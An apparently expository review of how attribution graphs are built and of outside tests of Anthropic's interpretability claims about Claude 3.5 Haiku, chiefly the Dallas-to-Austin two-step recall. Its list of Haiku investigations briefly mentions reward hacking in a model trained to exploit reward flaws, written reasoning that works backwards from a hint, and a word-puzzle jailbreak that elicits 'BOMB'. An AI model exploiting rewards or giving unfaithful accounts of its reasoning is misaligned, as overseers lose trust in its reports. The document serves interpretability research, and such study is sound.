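# Outside tests of attribution-graph claims about language models

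## How attribution graphs are made and what was claimed from them

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes to produce one word of its output. The nodes represent the words of the prompt, internal units that a person can often name, and the candidate next words. Each arrow has a number showing how much one node contributes to another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the method on 27 March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique and tests it mostly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released five months earlier. Similar graphs already existed, and Ameisen and colleagues credit the core logic to earlier work by Dunefsky and others.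 Anthropic's main additions were a different trained substitute for part of the model and the application to a production model.

### What happens inside a transformer

Claude, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. This running list is the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ in two steps:

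$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream. The attention step moves information between positions. For each position, it computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much information to fetch from each earlier position, and adds a transformed copy of that information to the stream. The second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function and writes the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

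Every component adds to the same stream, so the final state is a sum of contributions, and one can ask which contribution pushed towards which word. Trying to describe what each neuron does, one at a time, mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can also look mixed when concepts do not overlap but lie along directions rotated away from the neuron axes. In both cases, single neurons are a poor unit for interpreting the model.

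### Training a substitute with readable parts

Researchers have responded by training a second network whose units, called features, are easier to name. Each feature is active on few inputs and often matches a concept that a person can recognise. The best-known tool of this type, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal state at one point into a few active features. It does not show how one state produced the next, which someone tracing the model's steps needs to know. A transcoder addresses this by predicting an MLP's output from its input through a few active features, so the features stand in for the MLP's computation.

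Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Its features come in layers that match the layers of the model. The features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$ through an encoder matrix:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

Each row of $W_{enc}^\ell$ is the pattern that one feature picks out, and the product measures how strongly the pattern is present. JumpReLU sets the result to zero unless it passes a threshold and otherwise leaves it alone, so most of the activations in $a^\ell$ are zero. Every feature can then write to the MLP output of its own layer and of all later layers, with a separate decoder vector for each destination. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from all the features read at that layer or before it:

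$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has only the term with $\ell' = \ell$. In a PLT, a concept that matters throughout the model tends to appear as a chain of nearly identical features in successive layers. The CLT combines such a chain into one feature, which makes graphs shorter but also means the CLT can skip steps that the original model takes. Outside researchers later investigated this concern.

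Training minimises the sum of two losses, where $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output and $N$ the number of features per layer:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises feature activity. The tanh function rises and then levels off near one, so each active feature adds nearly the same penalty, however strong its activation. The length of the feature's decoder vectors is included inside the tanh because training could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen the decoders to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $c$ sets how sharply the penalty levels off.

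This loss does not depend on how an MLP computes its output from its input. Training favours correct outputs from few features, so a CLT that computed those outputs differently from the MLP would score just as well. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function, whose outputs would differ from the original's on unusual inputs. They hoped that using broad training data and requiring the CLT to match every layer, not just the final output, would make this less likely.

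The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was roughly 22 per cent.

### From the substitute to a graph

The replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of the outputs of all the MLPs and leaves attention unchanged. Errors in early layers now feed into later ones, and the CLT receives internal states that were absent from its training. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest CLT gave the same most likely next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, which made it harder. But Barez and colleagues caution that the figure comes from a small model and from short sequences of the sort the CLT was trained on.

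*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) distinguishes two easily confused standards. "Reconstruction" is how closely a transcoder matches the MLP outputs, and "replacement" is how closely the whole substituted model matches the original. A good replacement should also respond to a perturbation in the same way as the original.

Half the answers is too few for explaining a particular answer. So for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record two things: its attention patterns, and its normalisation denominators, the numbers by which layers rescale their inputs. They hold both fixed. Then, at every layer and position, they add back whatever the CLT got wrong:

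$$\hat{y}^\ell + (y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell) = y^\ell$$

The local replacement model now reproduces every internal state and every output score of the original exactly. This match is no evidence that the two models work by the same steps, because it holds by construction, whatever the value of $\hat{y}^\ell$. A CLT with random weights would match just as exactly, with the error terms accounting for nearly all of the match. The match also holds only for the prompt on which the error terms were computed, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a later study of open models, notes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for whether the two models work by the same steps, which can be tested only by measuring how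 they respond to perturbations.

What freezing buys is linearity. With attention patterns and denominators fixed, and with features bridging the MLPs, the direct effect of one feature on another is a plain multiplication. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_\ell\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

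The matrix $J_\ell$ carries the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$ forward through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The weight is how well the result fits the pattern that the target picks out, summed over the layers between them. The edge is this weight times the source's activation. If a source has activation 4 and the weight is 0.5, the edge is 2. If the target's other incoming edges are 1 and −0.5, its input is 2.5, and it is active if 2.5 exceeds its threshold.

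Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt tokens, the most likely outputs and the errors that were added back in. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and it has no interpretation, so a path traced back to one ends there. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended where it did. For example, after a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the output to the earlier "Sally" token but doesn't show how attention found that token.

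Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so pruning comes next. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to one. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A path's strength is the product of its edges: a node that supplies a fifth of the input to a feature, which in turn supplies half of the input to the output, gets credit for a tenth along that path. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This removes some nine nodes in ten and leaves about one edge in five hundred. The developers describe the thresholds as arbitrary,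 a compromise between keeping important paths and getting a graph that someone can read.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related ones by hand. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each for the word in different spellings and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D, so the researchers merge the three into one supernode. In the resulting diagram, supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed a supernode for saying the matching letter, and these feed "say DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) is one later attempt to reduce the manual work. To make the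 diagrams that most readers have seen, researchers therefore replace the model with a substitute, prune the resulting graph, and group and label its nodes by hand. Lindsey and colleagues call these diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

### How the developers tested their graphs

On this account, a graph supplies a hypothesis about the original model, and testing it means changing the relevant features in that model and seeing what happens. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale, from claims that a feature is present in a network to claims that explain the network's computation. They require the same kind of test for claims near the top of the scale.

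The standard intervention sets a supernode's features to a negative multiple of their original activations. Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, intervening at each layer separately would count its effect more than once. The developers therefore pick a range of layers, compute the altered MLP outputs for that range once, hold them fixed, and run the rest of the model. They usually keep attention patterns frozen. In the acronym example, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the supernode for saying "DA", as expected from the graph.

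Part of any such result is guaranteed in advance. Suppose the graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a word. The link from A to B is a fixed linear weight, so if the intervention reaches up to B's layer, B has to respond as predicted. The real test is whether C and the word's probability also change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence, and they fixed labels and groupings before measuring any effects. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues for this kind of evidence because the features belong to the substitute model, but the effects are measured in the original model's output. A misleading substitute would therefore tend to predict effects that don't appear.

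Setting features to zero was often too weak to change the output, so the method's developers had to push them well past their ordinary range. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. Pushing activations far enough along some direction can change a model's output without showing how much the model normally relies on that direction.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran checks that did not depend on a chosen interpretation of the graph, which serve as a baseline for the outside tests. On 20 prompts, they suppressed every feature in turn. The graph's influence scores predicted the resulting change in the output better than direct edges alone or the features' activations did. For effects of features on other features, the Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect of removing the source feature was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rank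 orders, with 1 for a perfect match, so links that were strong in the graph tended to be strong in the model.

The 0.72 figure is respectable but measures less than it appears to. The comparison used absolute values, so it could not reveal an arrow with the wrong sign. Each intervention also covered three layers, starting with the feature's own. Direct effects within those layers agree with the graph automatically, which probably accounts for some of the 0.72.

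A stricter test applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in their internal states. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of perturbation. Normalised squared error was already around 0.4. Over further layers, the directions diverged gradually, the sizes could become very inaccurate, and larger CLTs did somewhat worse than smaller ones. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results.

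The individual case studies came out well partly because their tests were less demanding. In principle, a graph predicts the effect of any one feature at any layer on any other. The researchers instead perturbed whole supernodes together, tried different layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and checked whether the results moved in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be "mechanistically accurate at a very coarse level". The agreement between predicted and measured effects is weakest over many layers, which matters most for explanations with several intermediate steps.

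### What the Haiku investigations claimed

Lindsey and colleagues reported ten investigations:

- **State capitals:** asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model reaches "Austin" partly by way of features for Texas.
- **Poems:** features for a rhyme word such as "rabbit" are active before the line that will end in it has begun.
- **Languages:** the same features carry "opposite" and "small" in English, French and Chinese, and separate ones select the output language.
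- **Addition:** for 36+59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another settles the last digit.
- **Medical diagnosis:** a pregnant patient's symptoms activate features for preeclampsia, a word absent from the prompt, and these lead to the follow-up question.
- **Hallucination:** "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off.
- **Refusals:** features for many specific harms feed general "harmful request" features, a link that fine-tuning apparently created.
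- **A jailbreak:** a word puzzle gets the model to spell "BOMB" letter by letter, with no internal representation of the whole word until it is written.
- **Written reasoning:** given a hint about a cosine it cannot compute, the model works backwards from the hint to a step that fits.
- **Hidden goals:** in a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, features for those flaws are active in every conversation tested.

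These examples are cases where the method worked. It gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and Lindsey and colleagues call their selection "undoubtedly a biased sample".

The findings also differ in scope. The narrowest claim is about a single prompt, such as that Haiku's answer to one sentence passed through features for Texas. An attribution graph is direct evidence only for claims of this kind. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish circuits for one query from circuits for a capability, which researchers define and test on a whole dataset. Lindsey and colleagues are careful to present their cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts.

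A bolder claim is that a mechanism is general, for example that Haiku answers two-step questions this way or that it plans its rhymes. The evidence for such claims is uneven. For the multilingual finding, the team went beyond its three prompts and compared active features across translated paragraphs on many topics. The features overlapped most in the middle layers, and more in Haiku than in the smaller model. For refusals, the team used 200 harmful prompts. The medical section relies on a few textbook cases, which the paper presents as a proof of concept.

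Ameisen and colleagues say they would like circuits that are valid everywhere but have only locally valid ones. The weights of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could in theory show whether a circuit holds across prompts, because the part of each connection that runs directly through the residual stream is the same for every prompt. But millions of features share that stream, and many of the largest weights link features that are never active together.

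The broadest claims are about Claude in general. The introduction to the Haiku paper says that the model "routinely" uses several internal reasoning steps, and its discussion refers to "remarkably general abstractions". Anthropic's public summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), asks which language "Claude" uses internally, without mentioning prompts. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, co-author Joshua Batson gave his expectation about planning ahead: "This is probably happening all over the place." The Haiku paper is more cautious, saying that its authors suspect similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but cannot guarantee it.

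An outside experiment on another model matters much more for some of these claims than for others. If Gemma or Llama answered the Dallas question without a Texas step, that would not affect the claim about Haiku on that prompt, but it would count against the claim that language models in general use the two-step route. Claims about Claude as a whole still need results on prompts that were not chosen because their graphs were easy to read.

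## What outsiders can rerun, and who built the tools

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Haiku experiments. To draw an attribution graph, a researcher needs the model's weights and a transcoder trained on that model. The weights are needed because the algorithm reads internal states at every layer. Anthropic has released neither for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An outsider could send Haiku the Dallas prompt and get "Austin" back, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step or had memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin.

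Outside researchers therefore look for the same mechanisms in other models, mostly Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. When they don't find a mechanism, it is hard to tell why. The claim may not extend beyond Haiku, the model may be too small for the task, or its transcoders may be too crude to show what the model does.

### The open tools

On 29 May 2025, two months after the papers, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that draws attribution graphs for open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the Anthropic Fellows program. Their mentors at Anthropic were Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, each first author on one of the two papers.

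*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that builds an attribution graph from a model, a set of transcoders for it and a single prompt. The library takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95 per cent of the probability, and traces their scores back through the model. It prunes the graph and opens it in the browser interface that Anthropic used, where the user labels features and groups them by hand. The user can then set any feature to any value and see how the output changes.

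The hardware requirements are modest. Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion parameters, runs on a graphics card with 15 GB of memory, available free through Google's Colab service. Larger models need up to 40 GB. A model's transcoders often take up much more space than the model itself, so the library keeps most of their weights on disk and loads them only when needed.

The manual labelling takes longer. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini for the labelling and grouping instead. That pipeline has been tested on only 15 reference graphs, all from one model, and it ignores where in the prompt a feature is active.

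People who don't write code can make graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing model features. Decode Research, which runs the site, built the web version of circuit-tracer, and by August 2025 users had generated more than 7,000 graphs. When Lin (2025) announced new functions that month in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, users could already steer Gemma's features on the site, but prompts were limited to 64 tokens, which is enough for a sentence about Dallas but too short for most written reasoning.

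Many studies rely on circuit-tracer, so a bug in it can affect many results at once. The project's release notes, Decode Research's *Releases*, describe one that the maintainers fixed in January 2026. The library had calculated errors without including the linear path that skip transcoders add from input to output. As a result, earlier graphs of Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 3 that used these transcoders have error nodes that are too large, which makes the transcoders look worse than they are.

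A second implementation helps guard against this kind of mistake. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, wrote one called Attribute at about the same time. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wrote another for internal use and described its trial on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*.

All of these programs need already trained transcoders, and training them takes the most computing power. In March 2026 a group centred on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Toronto released CLT-Forge, a library for training cross-layer transcoders. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report training one for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of the model's 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors and used 300 million tokens of text. Compression reduced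 the storage needed for the model's internal states on those tokens from about 20 terabytes to about four.

The cross-layer design accounts for much of that demand for computing resources. A feature at the first of 16 layers has 16 decoder vectors, one for each layer it can write to, while a feature at the second layer has 15, and so on. Over all layers, that makes 136 sets of 65,536 vectors, each 2,048 numbers long. The decoders alone therefore hold about 18 billion weights, while the model itself has little more than one billion.

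Draye and colleagues believe theirs is the first open-source code for training a CLT on a model of this size. But public CLTs for Llama-3.2-1B and a training library from EleutherAI had been available since August 2025. CLT-Forge uses circuit-tracer to draw and prune graphs, so it doesn't provide a separate check on that code.

### Which models have transcoders

The choice of models for outside tests depends largely on which models someone has already trained transcoders for. The summary below draws on the list on the *circuit-tracer* page of PyPI, the main index of Python software, as well as the release notes and other developers' announcements.

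| Model | Sizes (parameters) | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Yes | Two sets, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Yes | Included in Google DeepMind's release |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8B | Yes | None listed |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | Yes | A separate company release |
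| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20B | None listed | Yes |

Google DeepMind (2025) released the largest addition, Gemma Scope 2, on 19 December 2025. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes transcoders for every layer of all five Gemma 3 models. Researchers at Meta trained the Llama 3 8B set. Hanna, Piotrowski and their co-authors trained the Llama-3.2-1B set and the per-layer set for Qwen3, and the company BluelightAI has since released cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3.

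Every transcoder in the public per-layer set for the Qwen3 models has 163,840 features, whatever the size of the model, according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). The larger models therefore have fewer features relative to the width of their residual stream, so a difference between a small and a large Qwen3 model might partly reflect the larger model's coarser transcoders.

In April 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs that include attention, for Qwen3-1.7B only. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) credits the method to the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. These graphs have extra nodes for attention and list the features that caused the model to attend from one position to another, which is the step missing from the "Aunt Sally" example.

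Newer models have less coverage. In May 2026, Neuronpedia listed only sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and these can't replace an MLP. In October, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) came with newly trained transcoders. It compares seven models from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Mistral and Granite families. Three of the models already had public transcoders, so the new ones presumably cover some of the other four.

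Researchers sometimes have to trace a different model from the one they are studying. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines how chatbots respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. The team wanted graphs of the chatbots in its main experiments, but these lacked open weights or suitable transcoders, so it used three small models instead. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also had no transcoders. The team ran that model's responses through Qwen3-1.7B and traced Qwen3-1.7B's computations. The team presents its graphs as descriptive and makes no claim about what caused the responses.

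### The joint report of August 2025

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reviewed the early replications in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, which opens with an overview by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. In its section on replication, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen conclude that the new implementations "have reproduced many of the findings" of the Haiku paper. They describe the graphs as generally sensible, though some components could not be interpreted and some pieces were missing.

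This verdict combines getting the method to work on other models with finding Haiku's particular mechanisms in them. The evidence for the first is good, since circuit-tracer, Attribute and Goodfire's version all produce readable graphs on models that Anthropic didn't build. The second requires a separate set of interventions for every mechanism and model, and the word "many" leaves the success rate unknown.

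Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen add that the behaviours in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. This limits what outsiders can test, because they can't study how models plan a rhyme using a model that can't rhyme reliably. The report also describes some of the method's failures, including arithmetic structure that the graphs miss and error nodes that block the trace.

Another group in the joint report compared types of transcoder on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Cross-layer transcoders generally captured more of the computation than per-layer ones, even with equal numbers of parameters, though the gap was not large. Many outside studies use per-layer transcoders because those are the only ones available for their model, so their tools are somewhat weaker than Anthropic's.

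### Who is independent of Anthropic

Much of the outside evidence is not fully independent of Anthropic. Two Anthropic Fellows and two Anthropic researchers wrote circuit-tracer. Two of the four, Hanna and Ameisen, also helped write the joint report's conclusions about replication, so they were partly judging their own library. They also wrote *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which they describe as the largest study of its kind on open models. Hanna did that work as an Anthropic Fellow too.

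EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own code, which makes their work more independent. But Lin reports that Anthropic spent significant time helping other organisations understand and implement the method. That help makes a botched replication less likely, but it also means these groups did not have to reconstruct the method from the published description alone.

Researchers with ties to Anthropic have published some unflattering results. Hanna and Ameisen found that even the large Qwen models seldom plan far ahead when they complete a couplet. Stepan Shabalin, a Fellow, and Piotrowski, by then at Anthropic, wrote *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which questions how much transcoders add to the neurons a model already has. Shared tools are a more serious problem than these ties, because two studies that use the same library and the same transcoders may agree because of a flaw in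 the library or the transcoders.

University groups choose their own models and prompts, and some train their own transcoders. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois trained transcoders for Gemma-3-4B-it, a model that also takes images. Their test was independent but no stricter than Anthropic's. They ran all their experiments on the model with its MLPs replaced by transcoders, whereas Anthropic intervened in the original model, and they judged the changes in output by eye.

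The most independent evidence comes from researchers at universities or rival laboratories who patch or steer the model's internal states directly, without using Anthropic's code or any transcoders. Their results therefore can't be due to a bad transcoder.

### Which Haiku claims have an outside test

The multilingual claim has been tested in less detail than the claims about state capitals, rhymes and arithmetic. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the start of a Spanish sentence, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), and found one group of features for basketball and another for Spanish, which is consistent with the Haiku paper. The model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their usual activation throughout the text, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics", switching to English but still writing about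 basketball. This result comes from a single prompt and a single sampled continuation. Draye and colleagues also mention a multilingual analysis with cross-layer transcoders by Harrasse and others.

In late 2025 Hanna and colleagues noted that nobody had yet used circuits to study refusals, jailbreaks or unfaithful reasoning systematically. Several groups have since traced graphs in these areas, though mostly for purposes other than checking Haiku's mechanisms.

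*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the shapes of graphs for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers by Gemma 3-4B-IT, and finds average differences in measures such as path length. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports deeper and better connected graphs for correct answers to questions about retrieved documents. Neither result is evidence for or against the Haiku claim about "can't answer" features.

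The refusal claim has better support. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies small sets of features with a strong causal effect on refusal, and finds that features for harmful concepts feed into those that produce refusal. Lindsey and colleagues saw the same order in Haiku with a different tool. The 2025 paper doesn't establish whether fine-tuning created the link. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) examines jailbreaks in Llama-2-7B-chat, but its main analysis covers only the first six of 32 layers.

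Researchers studying written reasoning have built detectors. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) draws a graph for each step of a model's reasoning to check that step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses graphs of selected sentences to look for reasoning that doesn't match the model's computation. A detector can work just because faulty steps have unusual graphs, so its success doesn't show that any other model reasons backwards from a hint as Haiku did.

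| Haiku investigation | Outside test | What the outside work covers |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | Yes | The Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, with interventions |
| Poems | Yes | Qwen3 models with feature graphs, and tests without transcoders |
| Languages | In part | Mainly one Spanish prompt on Gemma-2-2B |
| Addition | In part | Graphs of small models, compared with results from other methods |
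| Medical diagnosis | None known | – |
| Hallucination | Related work only | Shapes of graphs for right and wrong answers |
| Refusals | In part | Harm features that feed refusal features, found with sparse autoencoders |
| A jailbreak | Related work only | Graphs of jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B-chat |
| Written reasoning | Related work only | Detectors for faulty or unfaithful steps |
| Hidden goals | None known | – |

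## Recalling a state capital in two steps

At least seven later papers have reused the Dallas prompt from the Haiku study. It is a convenient test because it is nine words long, small open models can answer it, and the expected middle step has an obvious name.

### The original experiment

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could use a memorised pairing of Dallas with Austin.

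Lindsey and colleagues found two routes from Dallas to Austin in the attribution graph. In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which make the names of capital cities in general more likely. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin". The second route leads from the Dallas features to Austin without passing through the Texas features.

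To check the graph against Haiku, the team suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened Texas and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Haiku named other state capitals without the Dallas features, and gave completions that weren't capitals without the "say a capital" features.

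In the most telling experiment, the team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for other places also worked, but those for some places that aren't US states had to be activated more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt. If so, Haiku's second step may be partly specific to US states, and not a general way of looking up the capital of any place.

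### What would rule out a memorised answer

Finding Texas features in the graph does not show that the model uses them to produce "Austin". Dallas is so closely associated with Texas that a model might activate those features even if it did not use them to answer. Suppressing the features is a better test, but "Austin" could become less likely just because the intervention disrupted the model.

Swapping the model's representation of Texas for one of California tests a more specific prediction. The prompt still contains Dallas, so a model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should still answer Austin. If it answers Sacramento, its representation of the state must be able to determine which capital it names. This reasoning holds only if the researchers change nothing but the state, because adding features that directly promote the word "Sacramento" would produce the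 same answer even in a model that never used the state.

Even a clean swap doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes, because a strong enough California signal could override a memorised link.

### The rerun on Gemma-2-2B

Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features. They found Texas features on the Dallas prompt and California features on the Oakland prompt. To swap Texas for California, they multiplied the Texas activations at the Dallas token by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value, presumably their value on the Oakland prompt. They intervened only in layers 16 to 21 of the model's 26.

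Before the swap, Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 44 per cent. Afterwards, "Sacramento" was the most likely word at 30 per cent, and "Austin" had fallen to 9 per cent. This swap changed only the state, so it counts as evidence for the two-step route. But it covers only one pair of cities, and a factor of ten is a very strong intervention. The paper also attaches these probabilities to a differently worded prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Either the swap also works on a reworded prompt, which would slightly strengthen the evidence, or the chart is mislabelled.

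*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* covers far more prompts on the same model, this time with per-layer transcoders. The team wrote 100 questions, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Their automatic pipeline found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of the 100 graphs. The team checked the other three by hand and found such features in two. The labelling model had been given each prompt and Gemma's most likely answers, which indicated roughly what to look for.

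The accompanying interventions are less open to that objection. Turning the middle-step group off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it, even on prompts that Gemma had initially got wrong. These changes are much smaller than scaling by factors of −4 and 10, so their effects are better evidence of what the features do in ordinary use. The team reports no swaps, so the results don't show that substituting a different state would produce that state's capital.

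### Tracing the model's own neurons

A transcoder's features are learned in training, so a Texas feature might have no counterpart in the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by tracing the model's MLP neurons themselves, which most researchers had considered too polysemantic to be useful.

Their attribution method, RelP, scores each neuron by its contribution to the output. Like the method behind attribution graphs, it freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators. It also freezes the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals, so that the contributions add up correctly. One backward pass through this linearised model then gives every score. For a neuron $v$ with activation $v(x)$ on prompt $x$,

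$$\mathrm{score}(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ is the output of interest, in this case the summed logits of the five likeliest next tokens. A neuron with activation 2 and a derivative of 0.3 contributes 0.6. There are no error nodes, because the method doesn't replace the MLPs with an approximation.

Before turning to capitals, the team tested the method on grammar, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model should continue "The parents" with "are", and "The parent" with "is". For each of four sentence types, the team used 300 such pairs to choose neurons and 40 others to test them. In the test they set all the other neurons to their average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

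$$\text{share retained} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in logit between the two verbs, $M$ is the intact model, $C$ is the model with only the chosen neurons working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If $m$ is 5 for $M$, 4.6 for $C$ and 1 for $\varnothing$, the chosen neurons retain 90 per cent of the preference. About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200, the share retained was close to 100 per cent, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of the preference.

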